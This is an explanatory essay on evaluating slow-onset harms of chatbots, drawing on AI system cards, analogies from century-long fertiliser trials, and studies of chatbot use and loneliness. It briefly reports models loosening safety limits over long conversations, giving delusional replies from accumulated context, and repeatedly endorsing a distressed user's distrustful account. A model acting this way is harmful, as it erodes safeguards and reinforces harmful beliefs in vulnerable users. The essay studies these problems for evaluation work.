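# Designing evaluations that detect slow-onset harms from deployed AI systems

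## What is a slow-onset harm, and why do release tests miss it?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Safety tests consist mostly of sending the model difficult requests and checking its replies. These tests suit harms that a single reply can cause, such as giving instructions for making a poison. Other harms develop over many replies. For example, someone who has a chatbot write all their letters for two years may lose the skill of writing them, even if nothing was wrong with any of the letters.

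A slow-onset harm is absent or too small to see at first and grows with repeated or prolonged use. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, similarly define "longitudinal effects" as effects that appear or grow stronger only as the period of use lengthens. Some of the most alarming reports about chatbots fit this description. According to the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), families of people harmed by chatbots describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from others, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. These accounts don't show how common the pattern is or how much of it the chatbot caused. To find out, researchers need either a study that follows people for long enough or post-deployment monitoring, meaning continued observation of a system and its effects while people are using it.

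### Four ways for harm to arrive late

The simplest case is a small effect that adds up. One biased reply about a job applicant may barely influence a manager, but a manager who reads hundreds of them may start hiring differently. A short study could in principle detect the small effect, since it is there from the start, but would need many participants to distinguish it from chance.

A buffer, by contrast, is a reserve that absorbs damage until it runs out. In long-running farm trials, fertilised soil turned acid for years while the harvests held up. Similarly, a programmer who hands most of their work to an AI system may get by for a long time on skills they already had. A short study of programmers' output would miss any loss of skill, however many programmers took part, so evaluators would have to measure the skills themselves.

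Harm can also appear some time after its cause. A pupil who has a chatbot do their fractions homework may not notice the gap in their knowledge until they start algebra a year later, perhaps long after they stopped using the chatbot. A researcher who stops observing pupils once they stop using the chatbot will miss this harm.

The last case is a feedback loop, in which the user's behaviour shapes the system's replies and the replies shape what the user does next. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible reading. Over many sessions, the assistant may keep endorsing the same account, in terms increasingly tailored to what this user accepts. Early results from a loop are a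 poor guide to later ones. An effect that grows by 5 per cent a round is only 1.6 times its original size after ten rounds, but more than eleven times after fifty. Real loops may not escalate like this, because friends, work and other events can weaken them. Li and colleagues present their example as a scenario to investigate, and the firmer evidence they cite comes from social media, where users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again.

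The same reasoning extends beyond individual users. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts catastrophes that follow one decisive failure with those that build up as smaller disruptions interact and amplify each other across a society.

### Changes in the user and changes in the model

In a loop, both the user and the model change, and an evaluator has to distinguish the two changes. Li and colleagues describe three processes that can change the model's behavior. The model adapts to the text of the current conversation, it may retrieve stored information about the user from earlier conversations, and the developer may alter its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how it responds. An assistant can therefore treat a user differently in June than in January with the same weights. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which the accumulated context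 of a conversation alone led models to give delusional replies.

A user's skills, beliefs, mood and habits can change even when the model does not. A person who has a chatbot write their letters loses practice even if the chatbot's writing stays the same. Developers can look for changes in a model by running it on long conversations with no human present, but to detect changes in users they need data from users.

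### How a release test works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with its Claude Fable 5.1 model in September, is a good example of current practice. In the simplest tests, evaluators send the model one harmful request at a time, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and record whether the reply helps with the harm. The "harmless response rate" is the share of requests for which it does not. The model scored about 94.7 per cent on its own and 99.5 per cent on Anthropic's consumer site, where a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before every conversation) adds safety guidance.

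Anthropic also runs tests over several turns of conversation. Its policy experts write a description of a user, including the user's aims and tactics, and a second model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. In the suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt, it gave harmless replies to 99.3 per cent of single requests but behaved appropriately in only 60 per cent (±14 points) of the longer conversations. On the consumer site, the figures were 100 and 94 per cent. The two kinds of test are graded differently, so length alone does not explain the gap. But reviewers who read the transcripts found that the model sometimes loosened a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

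Tests of single replies can also misidentify which model is safer. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) compares how models rank on isolated requests and in continuing conversations. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. One model ranked sixth on isolated requests but first in conversations.

Developers have begun to look past the single conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI also ran these tests with an added safeguard, "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations. However, OpenAI still scores the model's conduct. The same is true of its "emotional reliance" test, introduced in October 2025 in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. In that test, another model checks whether a reply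 breaks the company's policies on unhealthy attachment, but nobody measures whether the user becomes attached.

### Why acceptable replies are weak evidence about months of use

A system could score perfectly on all these tests and still cause a serious slow-onset harm. The scores measure how many replies or conversations break a rule, and in the cases above, the harm can occur without any reply breaking one. Raising a score from 99 to 100 per cent removes a real danger, but not the danger of slow-onset harm.

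Mitchell and colleagues describe a hypothetical user who gives ten signals of distress. The signals may reflect curiosity or an exploratory talk about mental health if they all come in one conversation, but may indicate a more dangerous pattern if they are spread over ten weekly sessions. The amount of text is about the same either way, so a model that gauges the passage of time by the amount of text could not tell the two cases apart. An evaluator who graded each weekly session separately would also miss the difference, finding one signal and one suitable reply each time. Session-by-session tests discard the dates and the fact that all ten sessions belong to one person.

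*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identifies three faults in static tests, which judge fixed inputs and outputs in isolation. These tests ignore how an interaction develops over several turns and occasions. They assume a universal user, although people differ in expertise and state of mind, and models adjust their replies to the person they seem to be dealing with. They also lack construct validity, meaning that they do not measure what they are meant to measure. For example, finding manipulative language in a reply does not show whether it changed anyone's decision.

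Longer simulated conversations partly fix the first fault. The third is the hardest to fix because model output contains no measurements of people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers can save effort by testing for a particular model behaviour, but only after experiments with people have tied that behaviour to a particular human outcome.

Reviews suggest these faults are widespread. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a common score). They found that 81 per cent cover only risks the designers had defined beforehand, and 79 per cent reduce safety to a pass rate. They point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers agents, AI systems that carry out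 tasks by themselves, and reports that none of 40 core benchmarks systematically measures how safety degrades over long interactions.

### Which harms take time

Mitchell and colleagues sort the long-term risks of chatbots into four groups and state, for each effect, what makes it a matter of time.

| Group | Effects on users | Why time matters |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Attachment to the chatbot; emotional reliance that displaces human relationships | Bonds strengthen as the system draws on past conversations; social habits shift only under sustained use |
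| Cognitive | Loss of skills; misplaced trust in the system's answers | Skills fade through lack of practice; trust drifts as use becomes habit |
| Epistemic (concerning beliefs) | Entrenched delusions; converging opinions; persuasion spread over many sessions; shifting goals and values | Small shifts compound, and the pressure in any one session is too slight to detect |
| Clinical | New or worsened anxiety, depression or suicidality; compulsive use | Escalation is visible only over a series of sessions |

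The table is best read as a list of things to look for. Some entries rest on studies of chatbot users, while the evidence for lost skills comes partly from older research on satellite navigation and sense of direction. Researchers also cannot rely on users to report the harm. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) treats long-term harms as different in kind from those of a single exchange, partly because the timescale affects whether the person can perceive the harm.

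### Trajectory neglect and its limits

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the mistake of underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, which people make because safety work gives priority to vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They wrongly conclude that a system is safe for sustained use because they found no unacceptable reply in their sample. Li and colleagues trace the neglect to three difficulties. First, a gradual loss of confidence leaves no record comparable to a dangerous answer, which anyone can copy and inspect. Second, causes are hard to assign, since a user who grows isolated while talking to an assistant may be isolated because of it, or may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Third, measuring these harms requires choices that an output test doesn't, including which outcome to follow, from what baseline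 and for how long.

They also limit their thesis. They do not rank slow harms above sudden ones, and they do not treat every change in a user as damage, since advice is supposed to change people. One study they cite found that companion chatbots gave users momentary relief from loneliness across a week of use. To show harm, an assessor must therefore specify an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to AI use.

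Researchers need to name that outcome before the data come in. A researcher who measures twenty unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, should expect one false alarm. Researchers also need to set the time frame in advance. Otherwise, someone who believes in slow harm can answer every reassuring result by saying that the damage will come later, and no study could count against the claim. Once both are set, trajectory neglect is a sound objection to a bad inference, but it is not evidence that any particular harm is happening.

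### Ways of studying people over time

Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of gathering the missing evidence. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to conditions at random, so the groups differ only by luck and by the condition. The control group does not get the treatment, so it shows what would have happened without it. Researchers often express the difference between groups in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of a measure across people. If scores on a loneliness scale have an SD of 10 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is one point, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

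Trials are the best of the three at isolating causes, but they have weaknesses because they ask people to take part on a schedule. Participants who know that researchers are logging their chats may behave differently. Some drop out, and this attrition distorts the result if the people who leave differ from those who stay. For example, if the most distressed participants leave, the product will look less harmful than it is.

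Field studies use diaries or conversation logs to follow people who use a system for their own purposes. They capture natural behaviour in large and varied populations, though companies hold most of the data. Their main problem is confounding, where something that affects both use and outcome creates a false or distorted link between them. For example, a bereavement may make a person lonelier and also lead them to talk to a chatbot every night. Heavy use would then be correlated with loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect on it.

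In simulations, a language model plays the user, so researchers can explore dangerous conversations without exposing anyone to them. But simulated users drift into unrealistic behaviour over long periods, and their distress does not prove that real people would be distressed.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining the three because each has different weaknesses. Combining them does not make up for a short trial, however. Four of the five controlled studies they describe lasted three or four weeks, long enough to detect a quick change in mood but far too short to detect the loss of a buffer that takes a year to run out.

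## What did century-long farm trials show that yearly harvests hid?

Farm trials provide a well-documented case of a buffer that delayed harm. In 1843 John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert began field experiments at Rothamsted, an estate north of London, to compare fertilisers and manures on common crops. They grew wheat every year on a field called Broadbalk, and from 1852 they did the same with barley on Hoosfield. Some plots received ammonium salts to supply nitrogen, which crops need in large amounts. By 1881 nobody had noticed any harm from the salts on either field. Crops on the ammonium plots failed only in the 1950s, after about 100 years, as Johnston and Chater report in *Experiments Made on Stackyard Field, Woburn, 1876-1974 II* (1975).

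Lawes and Gilbert also helped to start a near copy of these trials at Woburn, 30 km away, where the harm came much sooner. Farm workers sowed the first wheat there in autumn 1876 and the first barley the next spring. *Experiments Made on Stackyard Field, Woburn, 1876-1974 I* (Johnston, 1975) describes the layout. Some plots got no fertiliser, some got farmyard manure, and others got equal amounts of nitrogen, as either ammonium salts or sodium nitrate. The fertiliser rates matched those for cereals at Rothamsted.

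For ten years the results matched too. Lawes's 1888 summary suggested that farmers could grow wheat and barley continuously on light land if they used enough fertiliser and kept the weeds down. According to Rothamsted Research's *Early Experiments* (1977), yields on plots given ammonium began to fall after about 15 years, and barley yields fell most. The treatment record in Rothamsted Research's *Stackyard* (1970) puts the start of the decline at 16 years on one barley plot that had received only 43 lb of nitrogen an acre each year (about 48 kg a hectare). By 1898 several crops had failed.

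The soil had changed well before the harvests did. A drop of one unit on the pH scale means a tenfold increase in acidity. Johnston and Chater found that the pH of the ammonium plots fell by 0.6 in the first 12 years, which made the soil about four times as acid. So the damage was already well advanced in 1888, when Lawes published his favourable summary.

Woburn failed first mainly because its sandy soil had little or no chalk. Farmers around Rothamsted had long dug up chalk and spread it on their fields to make the soil easier to work, and they may have added as much as 200 tonnes per hectare before the trials began. Weather does not explain why Woburn failed first, because *Why do we make changes to the long-term experiments at Rothamsted?* (Poulton, Powlson and colleagues, 2024) gives very similar rainfall and temperature for the two sites.

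### How fertiliser turns soil acid

Bacteria in the soil convert ammonium into nitrate, and the reaction releases hydrogen ions, which acidify the soil. Chalk, which is mostly calcium carbonate, reacts with the hydrogen ions to form water, carbon dioxide and dissolved calcium, and rain then washes the calcium away. While plenty of chalk remains, the pH barely moves. Once the chalk is gone, further acid lowers the pH and dissolves aluminium, which is toxic to many plants.

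Crop damage can then come on abruptly. Rothamsted keeps a 200-metre strip of land where uneven chalking in the past left the soil at pH 8 at one end and below 4.5 at the other. Staff usually sow wheat along the whole strip each year, and it dies out where the pH drops to between about 5.0 and 4.5.

Sodium nitrate supplies nitrogen already in nitrate form, so it skips the step that produces acid. Johnston, Goulding and Poulton (1986), in *Soil acidification during more than 100 years under permanent grassland and woodland*, compared it with ammonium sulphate on grassland. Ammonium sulphate lowered the pH by up to 1.2 units, in direct proportion to the amount applied, while sodium nitrate raised it by between 0.5 and 1 unit. Decaying plant matter, dissolved carbon dioxide and air pollution also add acid, so unfertilised soil can turn acid too, but more slowly.

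### The buffer as a sum

A simple model describes the delay. Suppose a field starts with a reserve of *R* tonnes of chalk per hectare and loses *a* tonnes per hectare each year. After *t* years it has *R* − *at* tonnes per hectare left, so the reserve runs out when *t* = *R*/*a*, and harm begins around then.

Two hypothetical fields each lose 1 tonne a year. One starts with 100 tonnes and the other with 10. After nine years the first has 91 tonnes and the second has 1, but both have given nine normal harvests. The second field will start to fail around year 10 and the first around year 100. A harmless decade therefore shows only that R/a, the starting stock divided by the yearly loss, is at least about ten years, and it can't distinguish a field with 90 good years left from a field with none.

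These quantities are realistic. Johnston and Chater estimate that Woburn's light soil lost under 0.3 tonnes of chalk per hectare each year where it was fairly acid, and about 1 tonne where researchers kept it near neutral with repeated dressings. At Rothamsted, chalk made up as much as 5 per cent of the soil. The top 23 cm of a hectare weighs roughly 3,000 tonnes, so 5 per cent is about 150 tonnes. At a loss of 1 tonne a year, this would last 150 years, the same order of magnitude as the roughly 100 years it took for crops to fail.

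Real fields differ from the model in two ways that affect any forecast. First, the yearly loss can change. Rothamsted's scientists raised the nitrogen rates on Broadbalk in the 1960s and 1980s, and acid pollution from the air increased until the 1980s. If the 100-tonne field started losing 2 tonnes a year after year 50, its reserve would run out in year 75. Second, the reserve varies from place to place. In 1944, chemists mapped Broadbalk's chalk and found less than 0.1 per cent in some spots and more than 4 per cent in others. An average for the whole field would have looked healthy even though parts of it had almost no chalk left.

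Measuring the chalk would have given a much earlier warning than weighing the wheat. In the 10-tonne field, half the chalk is gone after five years, and a chemist who noticed could predict trouble five years ahead. The 100-tonne field loses only 5 per cent of its chalk in that time, which is easy to miss in such patchy soil.

Lawes and Gilbert came close to making this forecast. By 1881 they knew from analyses of Broadbalk's drainage water that ammonium salts increased the loss of calcium. Some 70 years before the crops failed, they had evidence that the reserve was shrinking, but the harvests gave them no reason to worry about it.

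### How researchers found the cause

A poor harvest can have many causes. Yields on Broadbalk fell considerably in the early twentieth century because labour became scarce and weeds spread, and they recovered once the staff began leaving sections of the field bare in turn. Someone with only the yearly totals might have blamed the fertiliser.

The comparison plots at Woburn narrowed the possible causes of falling yields. All of them had the same weather and the same crop every year, yet yields fell first where the nitrogen came as ammonium. Johnston and Chater's measurements imply that by 1888 soil pH had fallen by about 0.2 on the plots without nitrogen and about 0.6 on the ammonium plots, so ammonium itself accounted for about 0.4 of the drop. Researchers who only compared the ammonium plots before and after treatment would have attributed the whole 0.6 to ammonium.

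In autumn 1897 the Woburn researchers tried lime, made by burning chalk or limestone, as a remedy. They spread it on half of each of several plots at 5 tonnes a hectare. At the next harvest the limed halves gave more grain and straw. The lime could have helped by feeding the plants, neutralising acid or improving the soil's texture. To separate these explanations, J. A. Voelcker, the chemist studying the problem, grew crops in pots of soil from the plots. He concluded that acidity had stopped the crops from growing, though he could not determine what had made the soil acid.

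The remaining evidence came from stored soil. Nobody recorded the soil's pH in 1876, because the pH scale dates only from 1909, but the staff had dried and kept samples from before the experiment and from later years. The archive entry by Glendining (2022), in *Dataset*, records that chemists analysed the old samples in 1932 and obtained a pH of 6.1 for the soil of 1876. Johnston and Chater later measured stored samples again by another method, which gives lower readings (5.3 for 1876), and traced the pH of each group of plots from the start of the trial to 1959. They had to assume that the pH of dry soil does not change in an airtight container.

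The archive let scientists measure something the trial's founders had not known to record. Researchers who follow AI users could cheaply do the same by keeping dated samples of what people write or solve without help, before anyone knows which features will matter.

A cruder test had been available since at least 1865, when Augustus Voelcker, J. A. Voelcker's father, wrote that soil which quickly turned blue litmus paper red was certain to contain something harmful to plants. Repeating this test every few years would have cost almost nothing.

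### What lime did not repair

Sources differ on how well lime worked at Woburn. Rothamsted Research's history describes "an immediate improvement in the crop" and reports that each new dressing raised wheat and barley yields. Poulton and colleagues, citing a 1936 book by Russell and Voelcker, write that liming started in 1897 "but yields did not recover". Johnston and Chater refer readers to the same book for details of the improvements.

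Both accounts can be right if, as seems likely, they rest on different comparisons. A limed half-plot can yield more than the unlimed half beside it and still yield less than the whole plot did in 1880. Much else had changed since 1880. The researchers halved most of the nitrogen dressings in 1907, and the plots grew weedier. Poulton and colleagues also think, in retrospect, that cereal cyst nematodes probably reduced the yields. These microscopic worms attack cereal roots and can build up where farmers grow cereals every year on light soil. Lime would not have removed them. The side-by-side test is therefore good evidence that acidity did harm, but it does not show that acidity caused the entire decline.

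Some damage continued after its cause was removed. On Agdell, another Rothamsted field, club root (a disease of turnips and related crops) grew worse from the 1920s as the soil became more acid. Researchers corrected the acidity with lime, but the organism stayed in the ground and they had to give up growing root crops there. At Woburn, the regular fertiliser treatments stopped after 1926, but the plots that had received ammonium kept getting more acid for decades. Between 1927 and 1954, their pH fell from 4.0 to 3.7 in the wheat trial and from 4.4 to 3.9 in the barley trial, while the pH of plots that had never had fertiliser barely changed. Johnston and Chater call this result unexpected. It shows that a slow harm can keep getting worse after the exposure stops.

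Broadbalk fared better. The staff spread chalk there in 1955, before acidity had ruined most of the field, and have continued to add it where needed. *Review of world’s longest running field experiment underscores its continuing value* (Seed Today, 2024) reports a review's finding that farmers can maintain or even increase wheat yields with either fertiliser or manure if they control acidity, weeds and disease. Early harvests are therefore a poor basis for judging fertiliser, though the trials give no reason to avoid using it.

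### Separating nitrogen from acidity on Park Grass

After a century, a third Rothamsted trial, Park Grass, still had not separated two possible causes of species loss. Lawes and Gilbert started it in 1856 on old pasture to find ways of growing more hay. Within two or three years the fertilisers had visibly changed which plants grew there. Plots with ammonium sulphate eventually lost far more species than plots with sodium nitrate, but they also became far more acid, so nobody could tell whether the type of nitrogen or the acidity had driven the plants out.

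When researchers tested lime on half-plots in 1883, it had no immediate effect. Small gains in yield appeared only from 1885, so after a one-year test they would have wrongly concluded that lime did not work. From 1903 they limed half of most plots every four years, but used too little to stop the ammonium plots from becoming more acidic.

In 1965, researchers at Rothamsted divided most plots into four. They now give three of the quarters enough chalk to hold the soil at pH 7, 6 and 5, and give the fourth none. With the results in Rothamsted Research's *Park Grass* (2018), we can compare the two types of nitrogen at the same acidity. The plots below receive equal amounts of nitrogen and the same other nutrients.

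| Type of nitrogen | Chalk | Soil pH, 2011 | Plant species, 2010–12 | Hay a year, 2012–16 (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium sulphate | None | 3.7 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Sodium nitrate | None | 6.0 | 22 | 6.7 |
| Ammonium sulphate | Enough for pH 7 | 7.1 | 23 | 7.1 |
| Sodium nitrate | Enough for pH 7 | 7.0 | 25 | 6.5 |

Without chalk, plots given the two types of nitrogen differ by 19 species, but at pH 7 they differ by only two, so acidity accounts for nearly all of the gap. Running the original design for longer could not have shown this, because acidity and type of nitrogen would have kept changing together.

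The table also shows that the choice of outcome matters, since a plot that has lost most of its species can look like a success if only its hay is weighed. The ammonium plot without chalk has lost most of its species but still produces three-quarters as much hay as its nitrate counterpart. On another unchalked plot, which receives more ammonium, the surveyors found a single species of grass, yet that plot yields 6.0 tonnes a hectare, more than twice as much as unfertilised plots with about 35 species.

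### What short trials got right

Palace Leas, a hay meadow north of Newcastle, has received the same fertilizer treatments since 1896. *Impacts of 120 years of fertilizer addition on a temperate grassland ecosystem* (Kidd, Manning and colleagues, 2017) compared its soil and plants with the results of short experiments, which typically last under ten years. The short experiments tended to get the direction of the effects right, but their size was often very different, particularly where ammonium sulphate had made the soil acid.

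Hay yields at Palace Leas differed only slightly between plots in the first five years. Between 1976 and 2015, plots with manure averaged between 6.4 and 8.2 tonnes a hectare, compared with 2.7 to 6.7 on plots with only mineral fertiliser. In a 2015 survey, the two most acid plots had about five plant species per square metre, compared with 15 on the unfertilised plot.

The design was weak by modern standards. The founders gave each treatment a single plot and did not choose the plots at random, so some differences may reflect a plot's location. Kidd and colleagues trust the pattern more because it resembles results from Park Grass and a long-running German trial.

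However, early results don't always show the direction of a long-term effect. The plants that grew at Palace Leas at the outset are typical of soils with little lime, so the soil there probably had little buffer against acidity, and the effects could begin early. On Broadbalk, a ten-year trial would have shown only that ammonium raised yields, with no early sign of harm.

### A decline without a settled cause

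The English trials mostly provide evidence about acid soil and cannot show how common slow declines are in farming generally. For comparison, the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines has grown rice on the same hectare since 1963, usually three crops a year. IRRI (2025) reported planting the 183rd crop that April.

*Reversal of Rice Yield Decline in a Long-Term Continuous Cropping Experiment* (Dobermann, Dawe and colleagues, 2000) reports that yields of the best variety there fell by between 1.4 and 2.0 per cent a year from 1968 to 1991, depending on the season. On plots given the most nitrogen, the annual yield fell by nearly a third, from 20.3 tonnes a hectare in 1968–72 to 13.9 tonnes in 1986–90. Yields on plots without nitrogen fell by more than a third, so this comparison, unlike the one at Woburn, suggests that the fertiliser was not the cause.

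From 1991 the institute applied more nitrogen in more and better-timed doses, treated the crop against pests and disease, and in some years let the field dry out between crops. The weather also became sunnier. Annual production on the heavily fertilised plots returned to about 19 tonnes in years with three crops. Using crop models, Dobermann and colleagues attributed 54 per cent of the dry-season recovery to sunlight, 16 per cent to the extra nitrogen and 30 per cent to other improvements in management. They concluded that the rice had been short of nitrogen before 1991, but they could not determine why. The institute had analysed little of its soil in the early decades and archived no samples until after 1983.

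Decades of yield records established that yields had declined, but the cause is still unsettled. Yamaguchi, Angeles and colleagues (2025), including Dobermann, reanalysed the harvests from 1968 to 2017 in *Machine learning reveals drivers of yield sustainability in five decades*. According to AgNavigator's *AI Insights from 50 years of rice data* (2025), the new analysis identifies warmer nights as a critical factor in the decline, whereas earlier studies had mainly blamed a reduced supply of nitrogen.

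The decline in IRRI's field was also not typical, and generalising from it would have greatly overstated how common declines were. Dobermann and colleagues cite a review by Dawe and colleagues in which declines appeared to be less common at sites that grew two rice crops a year and had moderate yields. A separate review, *How extensive are yield declines in long-term rice-wheat experiments in Asia?*, covered 33 trials that alternated rice with wheat. Where plots received the recommended fertiliser, yields stagnated in 72 per cent of the trials for rice and 85 per cent for wheat, so they can have declined in at most 28 per cent for rice and 15 per cent for wheat.

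National statistics would not have corrected the mistake. *Scientific evidence of yield and productivity declines in irrigated rice systems* points out that these statistics combine many districts and reflect new irrigation, better varieties and heavier fertiliser use, all of which can conceal a decline on existing fields. Similarly, a country's output per worker might rise as AI spreads even if some workers were losing skills.

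### Where the comparison with AI users fails

Lawes and Gilbert decided which strips of land would get ammonium fertiliser, so a strip's later acidity cannot have been the reason it was treated. But people decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot and how much, so any comparison of heavy and light users is open to confounding, and following them for longer would not remove it.

The fertiliser also stayed much the same. Rothamsted's scientists altered their running trials only after long discussion, and ammonium sulphate is the same compound now as it was in the nineteenth century, so findings that took 100 years to emerge still applied to what farmers were using. Developers replace AI models within months. In the buffer model, each release may change the yearly loss, so a result from one AI model may not hold for the next. But any skill users lost while working with an old model is still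 missing when they switch to a new one.

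## Does chatbot use make people lonelier, and why do studies disagree?

Researchers have studied loneliness more closely than most other possible slow-onset harms of chatbots. Loneliness is a feeling of lacking company or closeness. It is different from being alone, and even someone with many friends can feel lonely, so researchers measure the feeling with questionnaires and ask separately how often people meet friends or eat alone.

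*Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes an online survey of nearly 3,300 people in Germany. Those who regularly chatted with a chatbot about current events or everyday life often felt lonelier than people who did not use AI for personal conversation, particularly if they were men or young. A single survey cannot rule out confounding or show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

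Some researchers assign people to chat with an AI system, some follow users for a year, and one team paid users to stop using one. Their findings range from no detectable effect to consistent harm, largely because the studies compare different things.

### Assigning people to chat

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and three kinds of topic. Some participants chose their own topics. Others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The researchers measured loneliness with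 an eight-question scale and asked about time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported several differences between conditions. Participants who used either voice ended up less lonely than those who used text, and those with personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their topics. The revised version reports no significant effect of any condition, meaning no difference was large enough to rule out chance by the usual standard, but it does report that people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whichever condition they were in.

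The first analysis adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, even though the assigned mode affected that time, and this may explain some of the change. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so someone who chatted for six minutes a day was a fairly heavy user in the text group but a typical one in the voice group. Adjusting for minutes therefore compares different kinds of people, which loses the main benefit of random assignment.

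The finding that held up, that heavier users were lonelier, is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial. Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, but they chose whether to chat for one minute a day or 28. Those who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have chatted longer.

The trial also could not show whether using a chatbot at all affects loneliness, because all nine groups used one. Loneliness fell slightly across the groups over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people, but Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could have caused both changes. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults interacted with a chatbot and their loneliness reportedly declined. That decline is hard to interpret without a group that had no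 chatbot, because something else could have caused it too.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include such a group. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, an AI companion app, or playing word games. Participants filled in a 20-question loneliness scale four times. The researchers found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

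This is weak evidence of safety, because with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 SD. Guingrich and Graziano also found that participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it affected their social lives more, for better or worse. Both measures were self-reported, and participants were not assigned to see the chatbot as humanlike, so the link could have several causes.

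### A chatbot compared with a diary and with a person

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, compared texting a chatbot called Sam with two other daily activities, texting a randomly chosen fellow student and writing a one-sentence diary entry. The trial assigned 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia to one of the three activities for two weeks. According to Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, the researchers instructed Sam to listen actively, validate emotions and express care, and students in both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day.

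Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about nine per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot group ended up as lonely as the diary group. The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of expressed empathy doesn't explain the result. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) suggests that giving support may matter as much as receiving it, since students were more likely to respond with care to a person than to the chatbot.

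Whether Sam looks harmful depends on the comparison. Chatting with it made no difference to loneliness compared with keeping a diary, but it was a worse use of the time than talking to a fellow student. The diary comparison is more relevant to someone who has nobody to text, and the student comparison to someone who would otherwise have messaged a classmate. A developer could truthfully report that the chatbot did no harm compared with a diary, even if many of its users were giving up conversations with friends.

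The trial probably favoured the human partners somewhat. Participants met them briefly in person before texting, and a fellow student can invite someone to a study group or a campus event. A third of the participants in that group exchanged contact details at the end. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, so the results may not apply to very lonely people.

Results also depend on when researchers measure loneliness. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about chatbots partly because they asked people how they felt soon after a conversation. Participants felt significantly less lonely after a 15-minute chat with a friendly and empathetic chatbot, about as much as after talking to a person, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* The relief recurred when people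 chatted daily for a week. In Li's trial, too, texting Sam eased students' negative moods straight afterwards, but after two weeks they were no less lonely than the diary writers. Regular conversations with a chatbot can therefore bring short-term relief without reducing a person's usual level of loneliness.

### A trial large enough to detect small effects

The clearest experimental evidence of harm comes from France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, assigned half of their 12,365 adult participants to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. Compared with the control group, those assigned to the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with life, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone.

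Osmonbekov reports that they also rated the conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did. A company that asked only whether users liked talking to its chatbot would have counted this result as a success.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026) is the study's pre-analysis plan, published before the data came in to fix the outcomes and methods. It made no prediction about whether talking to an AI system would help or harm people. The conversations might help people put their worries into words and give them the confidence to see friends, or they might encourage people to dwell on problems and take the place of friends. The plan named loneliness, life satisfaction and mood as the main outcomes, and the published results are adverse for all three. The researchers also committed to a correction for testing many outcomes at once, so it would be hard to argue that they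 searched through the data until they found a harm.

The number of dinners eaten alone deserves less weight by itself because it was one of three planned measures of isolation, along with lunches eaten alone and meetings with friends or relatives. However, Osmonbekov reports that the group assigned to the conversations also spent less time with friends and family.

The sample was larger than planned. The researchers had aimed to recruit 10,000 people and expected 8,000 to finish, which they calculated would let them reliably detect an effect of 0.06 SD. With roughly 10,000 people, even a difference of about 0.04 SD would be statistically significant, so the effects, though significant and consistently adverse, are not necessarily large.

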